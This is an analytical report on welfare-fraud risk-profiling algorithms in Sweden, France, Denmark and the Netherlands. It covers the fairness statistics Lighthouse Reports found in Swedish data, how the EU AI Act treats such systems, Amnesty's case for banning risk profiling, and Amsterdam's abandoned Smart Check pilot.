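If 10% of Danish pensioners were receiving money they should not, Model Abroad's precision of 10% would make it no better than choosing pensioners at random. If the rate is 1%, the model saves investigators a lot of work. UDK could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of pensioners.

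An official in Copenhagen's control unit doubted that the models were very useful, because the cases UDK sent usually involved no fraud. UDK's own control team wanted more of them, and the numbers are compatible with both views. Amnesty International says at one point that UDK must ensure that false positives do not occur, but the only way to guarantee this is to flag nobody. A more practical question is how much stress and payment delay an investigation causes an innocent person, and whether the money recovered justifies doing this to nine people for each one who was overpaid.

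### Sweden had results but no model

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, did check a random sample. Its model scored parents who applied for temporary parental benefit, which compensates them for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet spent three years trying to get information about the model. The agency withheld almost everything, including figures it had already published in its annual reports.

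In 2018 the agency's own supervisory authority, the ISF, had concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally. Lighthouse Reports (2024) and its partner instead obtained the data behind that conclusion by asking the ISF. The journalists, not Amnesty, did the statistical analysis, although Nolan was one of eight outside experts who reviewed parts of it.

Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes tests on a dataset of 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, with the outcome of each case. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random group gives an estimate of how often each kind of applicant makes mistakes, and the Danish figures include no such estimate.

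The journalists tested six definitions of fairness. One compares how often the model flags people from different groups. Another compares how often it flags people in each group who made no mistake. A third compares precision, the share of flagged people in each group who did make a mistake.

| Comparison | Selected | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women over 1.5 times as often | Women over 1.7 times as often | 1.08 times higher for men |
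| Foreign and Swedish background | Foreign background nearly 2.5 times as often | Foreign background 2.4 times as often | 1.20 times higher for foreign background |
| Without and with a university degree | Without a degree 3.3 times as often | Without a degree over 3 times as often | 1.19 times higher without a degree |
| Below and above median income | Below median 3 times as often | Below median over 3 times as often | 1.09 times higher below median |

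The case is clearest for women because all the measures support it. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often and was right about them slightly less often.

The other three comparisons are harder to interpret. The model was more likely to be right when it flagged people with a foreign background than when it flagged people with a Swedish background. An agency that cares mainly about precision could conclude that it should investigate even more people with a foreign background. But a parent with a foreign background who had filled in everything correctly was still 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation. If groups make mistakes at different rates, a model generally cannot satisfy both standards, so somebody has to choose between them.

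Lighthouse Reports therefore also compared each group's share of the people flagged with its share of the mistakes in the random sample. By this standard too, the model selected too many women, people with a foreign background, people without a degree and people on low incomes. Different mistake rates could explain only some of the extra investigations.

These ratios compare small numbers of parents, since the model selected only about one in 200 of the roughly 978,000 applicants. Most parents in every group were not selected. The data are from 2017, and the agency refused to release anything newer. The journalists could not combine characteristics, for example to see how the model treated women with a foreign background. They also could not explain the differences, because they never saw the model's inputs.

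The agency had its own fairness procedure. In the first step, it compared a group's share of the people selected by the model with its share of a random sample. The group failed if its share had doubled or halved, or had changed by more than 30 percentage points. The agency went on to a second step only if a group failed the first. This step checked whether the group's share of the confirmed mistakes was within ten percentage points of its share of the people selected. When the journalists ran the 2017 data through both steps, only people with higher education failed the first, because the model selected so few of them, and every group passed the second. Under these limits, the model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass.

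It is also unclear which flags were correct, because the dataset recorded mistakes regardless of intent. To estimate fraud, the agency used a random sample in which 20.2% of applications contained at least one wrongly paid day. It labelled every application with two or more such days as fraud, without establishing intent. Nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were therefore counted as fraud. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a four-day threshold would have reduced that share to just over 6%.

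Försäkringskassan did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that being selected for investigation is no disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. This is unconvincing, since the agency could hold back a parent's money while it investigated. The agency also argued that its models find more mistakes than random checks, which may well be true but does not address the complaint about unequal treatment.

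### A withdrawal without a ruling

In November 2024, Amnesty responded to the investigation by calling on Försäkringskassan to stop using the system immediately (Computer Weekly, *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*). The agency insisted that the system was lawful and kept using it. In a May 2025 report to the government, Försäkringskassan (2025) called risk profiles an effective tool against benefit crime and said it made only limited use of machine learning to develop them.

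In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse article among its reasons. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the machine-learning profile for temporary parental benefit just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November because the processing it had meant to examine had ended. In its decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY did not rule on whether the profile had been legal.

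In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency said it had stopped using the profile so that it could assess whether the profile complied with the EU AI Act. It also said it now received data on absences from employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate. If the data is accurate, the agency can check whether a parent was off work that day and has less need to guess from the parent's personal characteristics. Employers' records can also be wrong, as the Serbian cases showed, but a parent can at least see what to dispute.

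The journalists' investigation led to the inspection, and Försäkringskassan withdrew the profile during it. It is less clear how much Amnesty's call contributed. The withdrawal covered one profile for one benefit, and without a ruling, no precedent stops Försäkringskassan or another Swedish agency from using a similar model.

### France had code but no results

CNAF, the French family benefits agency, gives recipients of family and housing benefits a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score makes an inspection more likely. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained source code for older versions of the algorithm and published it in 2023. Those versions gave higher scores to people who had low incomes, were unemployed, lived in deprived neighbourhoods, paid high rent relative to their income, or worked while receiving the disability allowance.

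The code shows that these versions treated signs of poverty as grounds for suspicion, but not whether people with high scores had more often received the wrong amount. They may well have, since a benefit that depends on income is easy to miscalculate when income keeps changing, even if nobody cheats. In France, Lighthouse Reports obtained code and model files that it could run, but never the outcomes of investigations, so it could test who would get a high score but not how often the score was right. Even if poor families did receive the wrong amount more often, that would not settle whether it is fair to inspect them so much more often.

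In October 2024, 15 organisations challenged the algorithm before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on grounds of discrimination and data protection. Amnesty was one of the claimants. The evidence about the variables came from La Quadrature du Net's work on the code.

Amnesty also published a report on the British Department for Work and Pensions in July 2025, warning of bias in the benefits system's use of AI. The department's own assessment of a model for vetting Universal Credit payments had already found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly.

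## 2021 to 2026: The EU AI Act and the call to ban risk profiling

The European Commission proposed a law on AI in April 2021, six months before Amnesty published its findings on the Dutch benefits scandal. Amnesty first tried to get strict limits on profiling into that law. By 2026 it wanted public authorities to stop risk profiling altogether in welfare, policing and migration. The difference matters most for an agency willing to publish its model, test it and explain its decisions, which could keep profiling under regulation but not under a ban.

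### Satija's case for binding rules

Before the AI Action Summit that France hosted in Paris in February 2025, Satija asked governments to put the people "experiencing the sharpest human rights impacts of AI systems today" ahead of corporate interests (Amnesty International, 2025). In her view, the summit was already failing these people because its organisers had left too little room for civil society on the main agenda and had not helped advocates who needed visas, particularly those from outside rich countries.

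Satija said governments present automated welfare systems as "efficiency solutions" but increasingly introduce them together with austerity policies. This fits the Dutch tax authorities, who had to recoup the cost of their checks. But efficiency can also help recipients, as when Serbia's registry cut their paperwork. Satija also rejected the idea that states must choose between innovation and regulation, and attributed that idea to technology companies trying to avoid rules.

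Satija and her colleague Matt Mahmoudi cautioned in a MIT Sloan Management Review podcast that AI cannot fix human problems such as bias and discrimination, according to the podcast's summary. In Paris, she asked for law without loopholes. Police, border and national security bodies would have to meet the same human rights standards as everyone else, starting with research and testing. People affected by a decision would have a right to know that AI had played a part in it and how the system worked, because they cannot seek a remedy without that information. Voluntary codes and frameworks, like those the Dutch government offered in 2021, do not give them this right.

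Satija also listed risk scoring in welfare among the technologies whose use is "incompatible with our rights". If that is true, the agency should not have calculated the score at all, even if it explains it to the person. Her statement does not distinguish systems that need better rules from those that should not exist. Amnesty's work on the AI Act likewise sought better rules for some systems and bans on others.

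### What Amnesty wanted from the AI Act and what it got

Mher Hakobyan, Amnesty's adviser on AI regulation, was its main voice on the Act. Digital Watch's *European Parliament could legitimise abusive technologies under new EU AI law* reports that, before a European Parliament vote in June 2023, he urged lawmakers to ban systems that label migrants and asylum seekers as threats, and tools that predict border movements. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

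| Issue | Amnesty's position | The adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | A ban that clearly covers welfare systems like Denmark's | Article 5(1)(c) bans it, but only if the score leads to unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate bad treatment |
| Crime prediction | A full ban, for people and places | Article 5(1)(d) bans predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits |
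| Migration | A ban on risk profiling and on forecasts used to stop people | No ban. Annex III lists individual risk assessments as high-risk and leaves out forecasts of migration |
| Facial recognition | A full ban on identifying people in public spaces | Article 5(1)(h) bans live use by police, with exceptions. Later searches of recordings are high-risk |
| Public registers | Detailed public information on all systems | Articles 49 and 71 create an EU database, but entries on policing and migration are not public |
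| Impact assessments | Binding, with affected communities taking part | Article 27 requires public bodies to make one, but not to involve those communities |
| Remedies | Explanation, redress and independent oversight | Article 85 allows complaints and Article 86 gives a right to an explanation. The Act provides no compensation |

Soon after the deal, Nolan, Maryam and Kleinman of Amnesty Tech concluded in *The Urgent but Difficult Task of Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that it went some way towards protecting people but failed the most marginalised. The table supports this conclusion, particularly for migrants. The ban on crime prediction is also only partial. As Computer Weekly points out, police may still use software to predict where crimes will happen.

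Article 86 is an improvement for people on benefits because, unlike the data protection rule that did not protect the Dutch parents, it also covers decisions that a human makes based on a high-risk system's output.

### When a welfare system is banned, high-risk or outside the Act

A welfare agency breaks the ban on social scoring if its AI system evaluates people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment that is either unrelated to the context the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did, so a risk score is not illegal in itself.

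The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply this test to benefit fraud. The Commission considers it prohibited for an agency to estimate the risk of fraud from, for example, a recipient's internet connection, behaviour on social media or spouse's nationality, because such details have no apparent connection with fraud. But it lets agencies use lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit, since checking that money goes to the right people is a legitimate aim. The guidelines do not bind courts.

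According to Scottish Legal News' *Denmark*, Amnesty had asked for this guidance after concluding that the Danish system amounted to social scoring, which the Danish agency denied. The guidance helps Amnesty less than it hoped. The "Really Single" model would probably pass, because home size is plainly relevant to whether a pensioner lives alone. It is less clear whether "Model Abroad" would pass, because citizenship is some evidence of a person's ties to another country but is also close to the Commission's example of a forbidden input.

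The separate ban on crime prediction is unlikely to cover most of these systems. The Commission excludes administrative offences from it, and welfare models are mostly used to find incorrect payments, whatever the recipient intended.

AI systems that are not banned are high-risk under Article 6(2) and point 5(a) of Annex III if public authorities use them to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Point 5(a) seems to cover fraud scores, even if an agency argues that they only select files for an official. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but never Annex III systems that profile people. The neighbouring rule on credit scores explicitly excepts fraud detection, while the rule on benefits does not.

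A third group of systems falls outside the Act because they do not count as AI. Article 3(1) covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and recital 12 excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. This probably leaves out the Dutch student grant profile, with its three hand-picked criteria, and a simple registry that compares income with a legal limit. Data protection and equality law still apply to these systems. In *Automating Suspicion* (2026), Amnesty International objects that developers can avoid regulation by converting a neural network into an equivalent set of rules. An unjustified home visit does a student the same harm whichever technique led to it.

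### The high-risk duties do not apply yet

The bans on social scoring and individual crime prediction have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for welfare systems and the others in Annex III. Public authorities may have longer for systems already in use, since Article 111(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030 to make those systems comply, unless they changed the design significantly.

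The official reason, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The same law added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI-generated intimate images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material. So lawmakers were willing to ban more uses a month after Amnesty's call, but they did not ban risk profiling.

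The application dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* do not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, has been delayed until December 2027. A recipient who asked for an explanation today would probably be told that the definition does not yet apply.

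One of the amendments could help with a problem from the Danish investigation, where the agency said it had no results by demographic group. Under EU law, organisations that use AI may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The amendment does not oblige an agency to publish what it finds, so outsiders still have to investigate for themselves. Amnesty's Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit, published in December 2025, draws on the Lab's investigations to guide campaigners, journalists and community groups.

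### The argument of *Automating Suspicion*

Amnesty published the report in June 2026. Alexander Laufer, a researcher at its Dutch section, was the spokesperson in the launch notice, Amnesty International's *Global* (2026). The researchers surveyed 133 academic publications and consulted experts, but did not investigate new cases. Their argument has five steps:

1. Data cannot show reliably whether a particular person will break, or has broken, a rule.
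2. A risk profile treats groups unequally because the features it uses are unevenly spread across society.
3. Fairness metrics and random samples do not remove this inequality.
4. Human rights law allows unequal treatment on grounds such as ethnicity only if it is a necessary and proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim.
5. Risk profiling fails these tests, so it is discrimination and states must ban it.

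The evidence for the first step is mixed. Amnesty International relies partly on a 2020 project in which hundreds of researchers used 15 years of detailed data to predict six outcomes, such as whether a family would be evicted. None of their models was accurate. But this is weak evidence that it is hard to detect a false address on a grant application, because the address is already false when the application is checked, whereas the researchers were trying to predict future events.

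A better argument is that agencies seldom know who intended to cheat, so they train their fraud models on mistakes and treat the result as a measure of fraud, as the Dutch tax authorities did. Some of the models also predict poorly. Rotterdam used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' subjective assessments, to rank welfare recipients and investigated about 1,000 of them a year. The city's own evaluation found the model only slightly better than picking people at random.

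The Dutch student grant profile did much better than that. Between 28% and 39% of the students it selected had an incorrect claim, compared with 3.6% to 3.8% in a random sample. Amnesty International rightly replies that more than 60% of the selected students were still under suspicion for nothing. But it also claims, wrongly, that when fraud is rare, almost any targeted selection will find more of it than a random one. If officials checked only students whose surnames began with B, they would find about as many incorrect claims as in a random sample. Either the profile selected students who were more likely to have incorrect claims, or officials investigated the students it selected more thoroughly.

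Amnesty also argues that officials should assume a correlation is spurious until they have established a cause. But its own example shows that correlation can be enough for prediction. Ice cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather, so ice cream sales would help to predict drownings even though neither causes the other. Amnesty has a stronger case against treating someone as a suspect because of a correlation.

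The second step settles a question Amnesty International left open in 2021, about how closely a feature had to track ethnicity before a ban on proxies applied. Removing a postcode does little if a person's job, housing and spending reflect the same inequality, so Amnesty no longer looks for a list of safe inputs. The argument is persuasive as a warning that no profile is neutral, but it does not show that all profiles are equally unfair, since the gap between groups may be large in one system and tiny in another.

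Fairness metrics are meant to reduce such gaps. A developer can, for example, adjust a model until it selects the same share of men and women. Amnesty International objects that this spreads the harm more evenly without removing it, and that a model can pass the test for each group separately, such as women and migrants, but still treat migrant women badly. Random samples correct for officials having checked some groups more than others, but not for the inequality that makes some people's lives look more suspicious in official records.

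The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit supports profiling under strict conditions and uses random samples to test the criteria. It found no statistical support for using age or type of education, two of the three criteria in the student grant profile. The third, distance from the parents' home, predicted incorrect claims, but the auditors rejected it as too closely related to migration background. Amnesty criticises them for testing the criteria before asking why they were chosen. Algorithm Audit accepts profiling in principle but still rejected this entire profile, though only after students had suffered from it.

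In its legal analysis, Amnesty International accepts that reducing fraud is a legitimate aim, but profiling is necessary only if the selection has a sufficiently close causal link to that aim and no less harmful method would achieve it. Higher administrative costs do not justify unequal treatment on a protected ground. For comparison, Amnesty cites a European Court of Human Rights judgment against the Czech Republic, which had sent Roma children to special schools on the basis of scientifically disputed tests. Proportionality requires weighing the benefits of profiling against harms such as debt, stigma and lost income. Amnesty concludes that the harms always outweigh the benefits in welfare, policing and migration. A court might well prefer to judge one system at a time, as the court in The Hague did with SyRI. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights also takes a narrower view in its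 2025 framework, which tests whether a profile finds more violations than random checks. Amnesty considers that comparison shallow.

The proposed ban goes much further than Amnesty's 2021 demands, which left room for some risk scoring. It would cover simple rules as well as machine learning, apply even if a human makes the final decision, and extend to developing and selling the systems. Impact assessments and public registers were once central to Amnesty's demands, but it now proposes them mainly as safeguards for profiling in other fields.

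### How agencies would find errors without profiling

A ban on risk profiling would still allow some automated checks. Amnesty International accepts that an agency may act on a concrete discrepancy, such as a difference between the income a person reports and the income their employer reports. It also recommends simpler rules and better help for claimants, so that they make fewer mistakes. The line between risk profiling and acting on a concrete discrepancy is not always clear. Amnesty calls it too broad to select everyone with duplicate claims for a fraud check, although a duplicate claim is also a concrete fact about a person. The ban would also not have helped Bogdan in Serbia, whose trouble began with a supposed fact about his bank account.

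Officials without a model still have to choose whom to investigate, and they have prejudices too. The Dutch officials who searched for every Ghanaian applicant did so without a risk score. Amnesty International recognises that profiling by hand raises the same human rights problems, and wants investigators to rely on individual evidence. But that evidence can also be biased. In Denmark, most of the control team's cases already came from neighbours, the police and other authorities, and a neighbour may be quicker to report a foreign family.

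Random selection avoids this problem, and both Amnesty and the Dutch State Commission recommend it. Everyone has the same chance of a check, whatever their background. The student grant figures show what it would cost:

| Per 1,000 students checked | Incorrect claims found | Students with a correct claim |
|---|---|---|
| Risk profile | 280 to 390 | 610 to 720 |
| Random selection | 36 to 38 | 962 to 964 |

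To find 280 incorrect claims at random, officials would have to check more than 7,300 students, about 7,000 of whom would have done nothing wrong. Whether this is better depends on what a check involves. Many people might accept a short request for proof of address in exchange for equal treatment. Stopping payments or searching homes is hard to justify for thousands of people when there is no evidence against them. Amnesty's recommendations conflict here, because it wants fraud investigations only where there is individual evidence, and random selection provides none. Random checks are compatible with that requirement only if they stay light and officials wait until they find something concrete before investigating further.

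### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid the failures described so far by developing its welfare model carefully, an approach that supporters of regulation can argue would work. Over five years, the city spent hundreds of thousands of euros on Smart Check, a model for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025.

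The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose scores its staff could explain, hired consultants, tested for bias and asked welfare recipients for their views. An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers gave some past cases more weight in the training data, and the gap shrank.

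Amsterdam ended the project after trying the model on real applications in 2023. The model was again biased, this time wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. According to Amnesty International, it was also no more effective than the caseworkers it was supposed to replace.

Amnesty sees this as evidence that technical repairs do not work. One city's pilot cannot prove that in general, but it shows that a model can pass a fairness test on old cases and fail on new ones. It also weakens the argument that a model is at least better than biased officials, since this one was also biased and no more accurate than they were. However, the city found the problem because it tested the model in a limited pilot, and it stopped before making the model routine. The AI Act will require agencies to look for such bias and reduce it, but it sets no level of unequal treatment at which they must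 stop using a system.
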